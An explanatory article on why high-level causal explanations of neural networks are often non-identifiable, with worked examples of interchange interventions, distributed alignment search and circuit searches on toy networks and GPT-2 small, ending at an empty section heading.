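# Non-identifiability of high-level causal explanations of a neural network

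## What does it mean for a network to carry out an algorithm?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron holds a number, its activation, computed from a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs, so nobody writes down the steps in between. Anyone with the weights can list every multiplication the network performs, but that list explains little about how the network works, just as the voltages in a computer's chips explain little about how a spreadsheet sorts a column. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for a short algorithm that describes what happens between input and output in terms a person can follow.

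Two programs can agree on every output and still work differently, as when one multiplies by repeated addition and the other looks the answers up in a table. Matching outputs therefore doesn't show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. In a widely used causal test, researchers match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network, change both in the same way, and check whether the results agree. An algorithm that passes, together with its match to the network's parts, is a high-level causal explanation. The explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes. Several recent studies have found networks on which many incompatible candidates pass, and this is the problem of non-identifiability.

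### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that sets its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs, which are the variables that depend on no others, and then working forward. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) gives a small example with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. The first gate compares A1 with A2 to give B1, the second compares A3 with A4 to give B2, and the third compares B1 with B2 to give the output C.

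This XNOR model solves a task usually called hierarchical equality. The psychologist David Premack introduced it in 1983, and researchers have since used it to study abstract thought in infants and animals. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation within them, either sameness or difference. The answer is yes for AABB, since both pairs match, and for ABCD, since neither does. It is no for ABCC, since only the second pair matches.

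An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. If B2 is fixed at 1, A3 and A4 no longer affect it, while B1 and C still follow their own rules. In an interchange intervention, the constant comes from another run of the same system. The system first runs on one input, the source, and the value of an internal part is recorded. It then runs on a different input, the base, with that part held at the recorded value.

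A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as variables and weighted sums as mechanisms, so the same operation applies to it. Nobody knows in advance which activation stands for "same", and a number chosen at random may be one that the neuron never takes on any real input. Swapping values between two runs doesn't require knowing what an activation stands for, and it gives each part only values that the part takes on some input, though the combination with the rest of the base run may be new.

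### One swap, worked through

Geiger and his co-authors wrote a network by hand that realizes the XNOR model. It has thirteen neurons: four inputs x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four each, and one output y. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)              h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)              h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)    k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
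k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)              k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

y  = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)
```

An output of 0 counts as C = 1 ("same relation"), and a positive output counts as C = 0. The sum h1 + h2 is the distance between x1 and x2, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Likewise, h3 + h4 is the distance between the two inputs in the other pair.

Comparing the two systems requires a translation between them. B1 corresponds to the pair of neurons h1 and h2, and its value is 1 when their activations are equal, which happens only when both are 0. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way. The neurons k1 to k4 have no counterpart in the XNOR model. As an example, let the base input be 1110 and the source input be 0100, with B1 carried over from the source.

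| | Base 1110 | Source 0100 | Base with B1 from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNOR model: B1, B2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| XNOR model: C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network: h1 to h4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Network: k1 to k4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Network: y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's output, translated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the swapped run, the weighted sum in the last line of the network is −1.98, ReLU turns it into 0, and the output flips to "same relation" (1), just as in the XNOR model. Base and source both output 0 when left alone, so the swap can't have produced the 1 by carrying over a finished answer. It carried over the relation within one pair, which the rest of the network then combined with the relation within the other pair.

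The minus signs in the last line matter. With +0.99 instead, the swapped run would end at 1.98, and the network would also get plain inputs such as 1010 wrong.

Pairing each of the sixteen inputs as base with each of the sixteen as source gives 256 swaps for B1 and another 256 for B2. Replacing both from separate sources gives 4,096 more. The network and the XNOR model agree on all of them. This follows without checking each swap, because everything after the h layer depends on h1 and h2 only through their sum, and on h3 and h4 only through theirs, and those sums carry exactly the information in B1 and B2.

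### The general condition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call the relation between this network and the XNOR model constructive abstraction. It rests on an alignment between the two systems. The alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups, and sets aside any neurons that no variable needs. For each group it also supplies a map from the group's joint activations to a value of the variable. Put together, these maps yield a translation τ from states of the network to states of the high-level model, and a translation ω from interventions on groups of neurons to interventions on variables. The high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

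τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the model. This requirement is much stronger than matching behaviour, because it also covers changes that no ordinary input causes.

In practice, researchers choose the groups, and that choice determines the maps. If an input puts a group into a certain state, the map assigns that state the value the high-level variable takes on the same input. States that no input produces get no value. If two inputs put the group into the same state but give the high-level variable different values, no suitable map exists and the proposed alignment is wrong. When a map does exist, it shows only what the states would have to mean if the algorithm were right, so researchers still have to use the swaps to check that interpretation.

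Trained networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers use a graded measure. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the source and base are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA only measures how often the network and the high-level model agree on outputs. It therefore tests more than output agreement only when the pairs include different inputs. The score also depends on which pairs the researchers draw, and it compares only final outputs, not intermediate states.

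### Two ways to look for an algorithm

The designers of the thirteen-neuron network knew where B1 was because they had put it there. In a trained network, researchers have to find it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) sorts the methods for doing this into two strategies, "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

Where-then-what starts inside the network. Researchers look for a circuit, which in this literature means a subgraph of the network, some of its neurons and connections, that is responsible for one behaviour. They switch off everything outside the subgraph and compare what remains with the full network. Once they have a circuit that reproduces the behaviour closely enough, they try to work out what each piece of it does. The hand-written network contains a circuit in this sense. Set k3 and k4 permanently to 0 and the output is still right on all sixteen inputs, because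 k1 + k2 is already 0 exactly when the two pairs show the same relation. (The 0.99 terms become necessary when objects can differ by varying amounts and not just by 0 or 1, as they do in the larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction*.)

What-then-where starts from a guess about the algorithm. Researchers write the candidate as a causal model, search the network for places where its variables might be encoded, and score each placement by IIA. Early searches tried one group of neurons after another, which is slow and assumes that variables don't share neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) shows how this assumption can mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand.

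Their network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

```
h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
output: true if h1 + h2 > 1.8, otherwise false
```

The network computes AND correctly on all four inputs. The obvious algorithm has a variable V1 that copies the first input, a variable V2 that copies the second, and an output that is true when both are 1. Suppose V1 corresponds to h1. With (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source, replacing V1's base value with its source value makes the algorithm's output true. In the network, the same swap changes h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is below 1.8, so the output is false and the alignment fails. The other fifteen possible swaps for V1 all give matching outputs, so the IIA is about 0.94 even though the alignment is wrong.

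The algorithm does fit the network in other coordinates. The network's weights rotate the point (x1, x2) by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden activations back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs. Swapping the first input then gives (1, 1), and rotating this point forward again sets the hidden neurons to 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the output is true, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the correct output. Each variable is represented by a direction that runs across both neurons.

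For a real network nobody knows the angle. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, is the method that the 2023 paper introduced to find it by training:

1. Take a trained network and a candidate algorithm, and keep both fixed throughout. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions of it each high-level variable will get.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, carry out the swap in the algorithm and record its output as the label.
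3. Run the network on base and source, and multiply the activations of the chosen layer by a rotation matrix, which starts out arbitrary. In the rotated activations of the base, overwrite the dimensions that belong to the variable with those of the source. Rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Compare the output with the label, and adjust the rotation matrix by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the mismatch. Nothing else changes.
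5. When the matrix has stopped improving, compute the IIA.

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, which is an invertible recoding of the network's internal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form, in which a learnable invertible function, not necessarily linear, turns the activations into a new vector. This vector has one block for each high-level variable and another for everything that has no bearing on the behaviour. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the method to a Llama language model, with the search confined to a small subspace.

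The labels in step 2 come from the candidate algorithm, not from the network. DAS searches for a rotation that makes this algorithm fit, and IIA is roughly the quantity that the search maximizes. A high IIA therefore means that some rotation makes the algorithm fit. The more easily a rotation could have been found for a wrong algorithm, the weaker this evidence is.

The original experiments are fairly encouraging on this point. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality, with random vectors as the objects, and used DAS to look for the algorithm with both equality relations. The IIA reached 1.00 in the layer nearest the input, while a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60. They also tested a rival algorithm that solves the task perfectly but has only the identity of the first object as an internal variable. Its IIA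 stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in every layer, which is about chance. The test therefore distinguished two algorithms with identical behaviour, and they concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". Some caution is needed because the scores come from the same pairs that were used to train the rotation.

The same paper also has a case where a perfect score was weaker evidence for the algorithm. BERT, an early language model, had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it by a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect fit, again an IIA of 1.00, for an algorithm with a variable for whether the one word entails the other. But a further search inside the same subspace found a way to swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of 0.97 or better, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between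 them. The same follow-up search in the equality network did no better than chance, so that network did seem to store the relation itself, even though both networks had the same score on the main test.

### Identifiability

Statisticians use the term "identifiability" for whether evidence can settle a question of this kind. Suppose someone weighs a bowl of flour on a scale that adds a little random error to each reading. Enough weighings will determine the total weight, say 1,000 grams, so the total is identifiable. The separate weights of the bowl and the flour are not identifiable, however many weighings there are, because a 300-gram bowl holding 700 grams of flour gives exactly the same spread of readings as a 400-gram bowl holding 600 grams.

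A statistical model has a parameter θ, here the pair of weights, and each value of θ implies a probability distribution over the data. Basse and Bojinov (2020) give the standard definition of identifiability in *A general theory of identification*: the parameter is identifiable if different values of θ always imply different distributions. If it is not identifiable, no method can estimate it consistently, meaning that the estimates approach the true value as the data grow (Dufour and Hsiao, 2006). An assumption can help, such as that the bowl is of a make that weighs 300 grams, and so can a new kind of measurement, such as weighing the bowl while it is empty.

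*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to neural networks, with candidate explanations in place of the parameter and the observed effects of interventions in place of the scale readings. On this view, non-identifiability differs from noise. More computation may help if two runs of DAS disagree because of too few examples or an unlucky starting matrix. But more swaps of the same kind cannot distinguish two incompatible explanations that both have an IIA of 1 on every possible swap. The paper acknowledges that the connection is so far only an analogy, since interpretability researchers rarely state their question as a statistical one. To make it exact, they would have to specify which interventions count, which explanations they admit as candidates, and how they measure disagreement. An explanation is identifiable only relative to those choices. For the XNOR model,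 they would be the interchange interventions, some class of algorithms with their alignments, and the share of swaps that come out wrong.

Whether an explanation is unique matters most when it is applied to more than one system. Geiger, Harding and Icard use the XNOR model to describe both a trained network and an imagined three-year-old who succeeds at the same puzzle with shapes and faces. Researchers have carried out the swaps on networks, but for a child they have only her answers and how she copes with new examples. Suppose someone could run the whole test on her brain, and it passed. The child and the network would then both fit the XNOR model. If that were the only high-level causal model that either of them fitted, it would be hard to deny that they solve the puzzle in the same way, at least at this level of detail. But if each also fits rival models that the other does not, it is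 unclear whether their internal organization is the same.

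## How many explanations fit a small network?

Two different algorithms can both have perfect IIA on the same network, and a very small network is enough to show this. Its inputs x1, x2 and x3 are each 0 or 1. Its output y is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer copies the inputs, and three more neurons then compute functions of the sum of the copies, s = h1 + h2 + h3.

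```
h1 = x1            h2 = x2                h3 = x3
k1 = ReLU(s)       k2 = ReLU(s − 1)       k3 = ReLU(s − 2)

y  = k1 − 2·k2 + 2·k3
```

For sums of 0, 1, 2 and 3, y comes out as 0, 1, 0 and 1.

Someone working out the parity by hand would probably do it in two steps, which can be chosen in more than one way. XOR, the opposite of XNOR, outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. One algorithm takes the XOR of bits 1 and 2, stores it in a variable V, and then takes the XOR of V and bit 3. Another takes the XOR of bits 2 and 3, stores it in a variable W, and then takes the XOR of bit 1 and W. Let V correspond to the neurons h1 and h2, and W to h2 and h3. The table shows one swap for each variable, with 011 as the base and 110 as the source.

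| | Base 011 | Source 110 | Base with h1, h2 from the source | Base with h2, h3 from the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network: h1, h2, h3 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Network: y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First algorithm: V, output | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | – |
| Second algorithm: W, output | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | – | 1, 1 |

Both swaps change the output from 0 to 1, as the algorithms predict, and the predictions also hold for the other pairs of inputs. After a swap of h1 and h2, the network outputs the parity of the source's first two bits and the base's third bit, and the first algorithm does the same when V comes from the source. The same reasoning applies to W. Each algorithm therefore has an IIA of 1 over all 64 pairs of base and source, as does a third algorithm that starts with bits 1 and 3. The network adds all three bits in one step, and none of its neurons holds the parity of just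 two.

### All the explanations of one XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard search for such cases in trained networks small enough for a computer to go through the candidates one by one. Their first network computes the XOR of two bits and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran four searches on it, two for each of the paper's two strategies.

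The where-then-what strategy starts with a circuit search. The search tested every possible subgraph alone, with all other neurons and connections removed, and counted it as perfect if it still got every example right. The network has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep. Eighty-five circuits were perfect.

An interpretation search then looked for ways to read each perfect circuit as a set of logic gates. Going layer by layer, it looked for a cutoff for each neuron, so that activations above the cutoff counted as 1 and those below it as 0. A cutoff was acceptable if the neuron's 0s and 1s followed from those of the neurons feeding into it. When several cutoffs were acceptable, the search continued from each. It found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

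For what-then-where, an algorithm search first lists the 56 ways to write XOR as a formula of AND, OR and negation that is at most three levels deep. A mapping search then takes one algorithm, tries every way of assigning its intermediate gates to groups of neurons, and scores each assignment by IIA. The researchers tested only two algorithms on this first network, and each had more than one mapping with a perfect IIA of 1. Together they had 159 perfect mappings, even counting only one of two mappings when the neuron groups of one contain those of the other.

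The paper gives the total as 159 + 45,543 explanations. The 159 are pairs of an algorithm and a placement. The 45,543 is 85 times 535.8, so these explanations are pairs of a circuit and an interpretation.

### Why one circuit has so many interpretations

An invented example shows where the hundreds of interpretations come from. This network also computes XOR, with an output of true if y is above 0.5:

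```
h1 = 2·x1 + x2      h2 = x1 + 2·x2
k1 = h1 + h2        k2 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3)

y  = (k1 − 2·k2) / 3
```

| Input | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

h1 is an OR gate with a cutoff between 0 and 1, a copy of x1 with a cutoff between 1 and 2, and an AND gate with a cutoff between 2 and 3. h2 has the same options, with x2 in place of x1. Of the nine combinations, six lump together inputs that need different outputs, so the search would reject them. The other three are consistent: h1 as OR with h2 as AND, h1 as AND with h2 as OR, and h1 as a copy of x1 with h2 as a copy of x2. In the last case, the OR and the AND come one layer later, in k1 and k2. Six hidden neurons with three cutoffs each would allow 729 combinations before the search rejects any, so an average in the hundreds is not very surprising.

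However, all three interpretations would fail under interchange interventions. If h1 and h2 are copies of the inputs, replacing h1 in the base 01 with its value from the source 10 gives both neurons an activation of 2. Then y is about 0.67 and the network outputs true, but the algorithm predicts the XOR of 1 and 1, which is false. If h1 is OR and h2 is AND, replacing h1 in the same base with its value from the source 11 gives activations of 3 and 2. The network then outputs false, but the algorithm predicts true. The third interpretation fails in the mirror-image case.

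The consistency check uses only ordinary runs of the network, so it is a much weaker test than IIA. An interpretation can be among the 45,543 without correctly predicting the result of a single swap. The 159 mappings all passed a causal test, so they are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on interventions to find the algorithm.

Removing parts of a network is also a weak test, for a different reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a network makes two copies, a and b, of one input bit and joins them with OR. The output is still right when either copy is removed, so there are two perfect circuits of the same size, and preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them. Swaps can rule both out. With 1 as the base and 0 as the source, replacing a alone leaves the output at 1, because b is still 1. If a alone carried the bit, the output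 would have changed to 0. Only swapping both copies has the effect expected from changing the bit. The paper calls this overdetermination, meaning that several parts are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, and recommends more targeted interventions. The parity network shows a limit of that advice, because its rival explanations had already passed every swap.

### Larger networks, more tasks, longer training

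The counts from a single XOR network could be a fluke, so Méloux and colleagues repeated them on many other networks. Each has two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons, and one output for each logic gate it computes. They trained the networks on 0s and 1s with a little random noise, and stopped once the mean squared error fell below 0.001 per gate.

The counts rose steeply with network size. As k went from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. More neurons mean more candidates, but the counts could still have fallen if a small part of the larger networks had done all the computation and left the rest inactive. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

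Some of this growth comes from the larger search space. With one output, a network has 10 connections and about a thousand possible subgraphs at k = 2, and 40 connections and about a trillion subgraphs at k = 5. The researchers couldn't enumerate that many, so in these experiments they considered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the components. The medians don't measure how easily a random candidate passes, but a single rival is enough to make an explanation non-identifiable.

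The plotted counts exclude networks for which a search found no explanation, so the medians describe only networks that the chosen kind of explanation fits at least once. The excluded networks show a different failure, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls misspecification, meaning that even the best admissible explanation fits poorly. An example would be a network that computes XOR without any neuron behaving like a logic gate.

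Training on several tasks had the opposite effect from increasing the network's size. With k fixed at 3, the researchers trained networks to compute between one and six gates in parallel from the same two inputs. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates but showed no clear change beyond that. The researchers had expected a decline, reasoning that a network with more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently and have fewer to spare for each. This is the paper's most encouraging result for people who study large models, since those models learn a great many tasks at once. But the networks tested had only six hidden neurons, and the decline stopped well before the explanations became unique.

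The way a network is trained mattered less. Training stops at a small but nonzero error, so the extra explanations might come from networks that hadn't quite learned their gate. The researchers varied the error at which training stops and concluded that better training may reduce the number of explanations but is unlikely to solve the problem alone. Noise in the training inputs lowered the number of perfect circuits but raised the total number of interpretations. It had no significant effect on the mappings.

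*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later study of small networks on Boolean tasks, also found that larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. It tried to train networks to have a single circuit, using methods that push many weights to zero or keep the neurons' weights from overlapping, but these methods correlated only weakly with having one.

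### From logic gates to handwritten digits

Networks of realistic size are too large for full enumeration, but a researcher can show that there are many circuits by searching only part of a network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s in MNIST images. The network has 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of 3 neurons and a single output. They split it at the first 3-neuron layer, ran the training images through the front part, and used the resulting activations as inputs to the back part. The back part has only 21 connections, which made the circuit search feasible, and they found 3,209 valid circuits.

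From this they infer that the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits, provided that the front part contains at least one. The inference holds, because the front part can always be left whole, but it supports less than the size of the network might suggest. The 3,209 circuits differ only in the back part, which is about as small as the XOR network. Before an image reaches the back part, the front part reduces its 784 pixels to three numbers and may already have largely distinguished the digits. If each number is already close to a final answer, it's no surprise that thousands of subgraphs can pass it on. The experiment also counts only circuits, so it doesn't show that several algorithms would pass the swaps in a network of this kind.

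The researchers accept that large models might be different, but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would disappear with scale. In later work, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds alternatives more often when a language model has low confidence in its answer.

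### What counts as a different explanation

The totals depend on which explanations count as different. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. To remove some trivial duplicates, the researchers ignored relabellings that only exchange 0 and 1, and in the larger experiments they also left out algorithms that differ only in negated gates. But they still counted two circuits as different even if only a single connection differed.

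The thirteen-neuron network that Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote by hand shows how much unneeded neurons can inflate a count of circuits. It works with both k3 and k4, with either one alone, or with neither, which already makes four perfect circuits. Removing single connections would give more. Yet they wrote the network to carry out one algorithm, and few people would say that it solves the task in four ways. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports a similar result for trained networks. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, while the circuits became more redundant. A network can therefore have many circuits but only one route from input to output.

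So the 45,702 explanations are not all separate theories of how the XOR network works. A stricter count would merge all explanations that use the same algorithm, wherever they place the gates. For the mapping search on the XOR network, this would reduce the count from 159 to 2, because the researchers tested two algorithms and both fitted perfectly. Two would still support the main finding that the explanation is not identifiable, unless the two algorithms turn out not to conflict.

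The searches probably also missed some explanations. The interpretation search assigns every gate to a single neuron, so it can't find a gate whose value depends on several neurons together, as V does in the parity network. The mapping search allows groups, but only of whole neurons, so it would miss a variable that lies along a diagonal direction in the activation space of two neurons, like the ones that DAS recovered in the AND network by rotating the activations. For the XOR network, 54 of the 56 formulas remained untested. The counts therefore probably understate how many explanations the criteria would accept, even though they are too high for someone who cares only about the algorithm.

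### Would full causal abstraction leave only one?

A more fundamental objection is that IIA is only a proxy for constructive abstraction, and the surplus explanations might fail the full condition. IIA measured by changing one variable at a time tests only part of that condition, leaving out, for instance, the swaps that Geiger and colleagues define for several variables at once, each with its own source.

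Méloux and colleagues make the same point about their own test. In their view, causal abstraction would require an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal justification for every component it leaves out. They consider stricter criteria of this kind promising. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that adding interventions never increases the number of explanations that fit perfectly, and some of the 159 mappings might well fail the stricter criteria.

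The parity network shows that this isn't always enough. If we give the first algorithm another variable, U, which copies bit 3 and corresponds to h3, every neuron in the first hidden layer belongs to a variable. When we set h1, h2 and h3 to any combination of 0s and 1s, including combinations that no single input would produce, the network outputs their parity. The algorithm sets V to the XOR of h1 and h2, sets U to h3, and outputs the XOR of V and U, which is the same number. The condition for constructive abstraction therefore holds for every intervention of this kind, and both the intermediate values and the outputs agree.

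The second algorithm meets the condition in the same way, with h2 and h3 as one group and h1 as the other. Changing a single neuron doesn't distinguish the two algorithms either. Flipping only h1 corresponds to changing V in the first algorithm and to changing the copy of bit 1 in the second, and both correctly predict that the output will flip.

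## Do language models have one circuit per task?

A language model is a network trained to predict how a text continues. Even a small one has far too many subgraphs to test one by one, so researchers use a search procedure that returns one circuit for a task. They often call the result *the* circuit for that task. To find out whether other circuits would pass the same test, they have to search again and steer away from the one already found.

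### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence comes from one task and one model, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom handed a ball to", which should continue with "Anna", the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the other one in 99.3% of cases. A simple algorithm solves the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

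GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP. An attention head carries information from earlier words to the current one. Its queries and keys determine which words it attends to, and its values determine what it carries over. An MLP is a block of neurons that processes each word position separately. All these components read from a running total, called the residual stream, and add their output to it. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can subtract one component's contribution from what a single later component reads without altering any other connection. Each connection from one component to a later one is called an edge, and GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges.

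Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that matches the algorithm. Some heads detect the repeated name, others reduce attention to it, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains two "negative name movers", which attend to the correct name but lower its score.

### Driving two searches apart

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for further circuits by making overlap costly. They started from an existing search method, DiscoGP, which gives every edge e an adjustable number l_e. The larger this number, the closer σ(l_e) is to 1 and the more likely the edge is to stay. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers, but never the model's weights, to reduce a sum of penalties:

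L = L_fidelity + λ_s·L_sparsity + λ_c·L_complete + λ_o·L_overlap

The fidelity term penalizes wrong answers from the subgraph when it runs alone, and the sparsity term penalizes extra edges. The completeness term penalizes a subgraph if the rest of the network can still do the task. Chen and colleagues added the overlap term, which penalizes reusing edges from earlier circuits but still allows it. This term is the sum of σ(l_e) over all edges in earlier circuits, divided by the total number of edges.

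On the indirect object task, the researchers found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all edges outside it set to zero, each circuit still gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 100% of the time. The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that occur in either. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46. When the researchers dropped the overlap penalty and changed only the random starting point, the overlap was 18.5%, so an ordinary repeat of the search would have made the circuit look more stable than it is. On grammar and code documentation tasks, they found pairs with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0% and accuracies above 91%.

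One of the paper's control results is evidence against the idea that GPT-2 small does the task twice, in two nearly separate places. Removing the first circuit's edges from the full network lowers accuracy to 46.2%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain. If the second circuit did the task independently, the network should still answer correctly. Either the 96 shared edges matter much more than their number suggests, or the edges outside both circuits interfere once the first circuit is removed.

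### Twenty circuits and a three-edge core

Chen and colleagues then ran the search twenty times with the penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 edges, more than a fifth of the network, but only 11 edges appeared in all twenty. The researchers take this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core. But each circuit contains only about 3% of the network's edges, so chance alone would leave practically none in all twenty. Eleven is a lot in comparison, especially since the search penalized reusing edges.

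These shared edges also do much of the work. When the researchers intersected the circuits and ran only what remained, eleven edges were enough for more than 90% accuracy. They tried every smaller subgraph of this core and found one with three edges that still reaches 86.7%. It is a chain from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. They then cut these edges from the otherwise complete network:

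| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize their finding that no single edge is indispensable. But the network fails when any two are removed. The damaged network's 31% accuracy is well below chance, so it usually prefers the wrong name.

Head 10.7 is a surprising place to find such a circuit, because it is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers and works against the right answer in the intact network. Zeroing may explain how it produces the right answer here. The three-edge circuit supplies the head's values but leaves the inputs to its queries and keys at zero, so its attention should spread evenly over the sentence. The head would then push down every name in proportion to how often it occurs. "Tom" occurs twice and "Anna" once, so "Anna" would come out ahead. If this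 is right, the three-edge circuit solves the task by a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues also removed all three edges from the circuits they had found, and the average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded the edges from the search, it no longer found circuits with an accuracy above 80%. Both results suggest that the core as a whole is needed. Chen and colleagues argue that it is needed only because the task mixes two kinds of sentence. In some, the repeated name comes second in the opening clause ("Anna and Tom … Tom"), and in others it comes first ("Tom and Anna … Tom"). When they treated the two kinds as separate tasks, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each without any of the three edges. But separating them also makes the task easier. If the repeated name always comes second, the answer is always the first name in the sentence, and a circuit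 could copy it without detecting any repetition. An accurate circuit for the easier task therefore doesn't show that a circuit could do the original task without the core.

The choice of examples matters in other cases too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on each of two tasks and on an even mixture of both. Only the circuit from the mixture reproduces the model's behaviour on both tasks. A search returns one circuit for any set of prompts, so finding a single circuit is not evidence that the prompts form a single task.

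Pythia-160M, another small language model, also had many circuits with few shared edges. The twenty circuits averaged 2,215 edges each and had 39 in common, but their accuracy was only about 80%, so they explain less of the behaviour.

### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the surplus. It draws on superposition, the idea that a network represents many features in overlapping directions of the same space, so that different combinations of parts can add up to nearly the same result. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

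1. Assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the output scores on each prompt, so that the effect of a circuit is the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. Divide the space of possible sums into cells of width δ. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall into the same cell, and their scores differ by at most δ.
3. If there are enough circuits per cell, some pair in the same cell has few edges in common.
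4. Suppose the model's preferred answer leads every other answer by at least γ. Changing each score by less than γ/2 can't alter which answer comes first, so a circuit whose scores stay that close to the full network's gives the same answers.

The number of circuits with s of the E edges is the binomial coefficient C(E, s). There are at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D cells, where B is the largest contribution an edge can make and D is the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt.

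The number of circuits grows very quickly with the size of the network, which fits the rising counts in toy networks. But the number of cells grows just as quickly with the number of prompts. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and each MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. With ten cells per score, 47 scores are enough for the cells to outnumber the circuits, so the guarantee covers at most 46 prompts, even with only one score per prompt. Different circuits may well agree on more prompts than that, but the counting argument doesn't prove that they do.

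The proof also has a gap between steps 2 and 4. Two circuits that share a cell agree with each other, but they could agree on the wrong answer. The proof assumes that the circuits stay close to the full network. It makes non-uniqueness plausible in large networks, but it doesn't account for the particular circuits that the searches found.

### What replaces a removed component?

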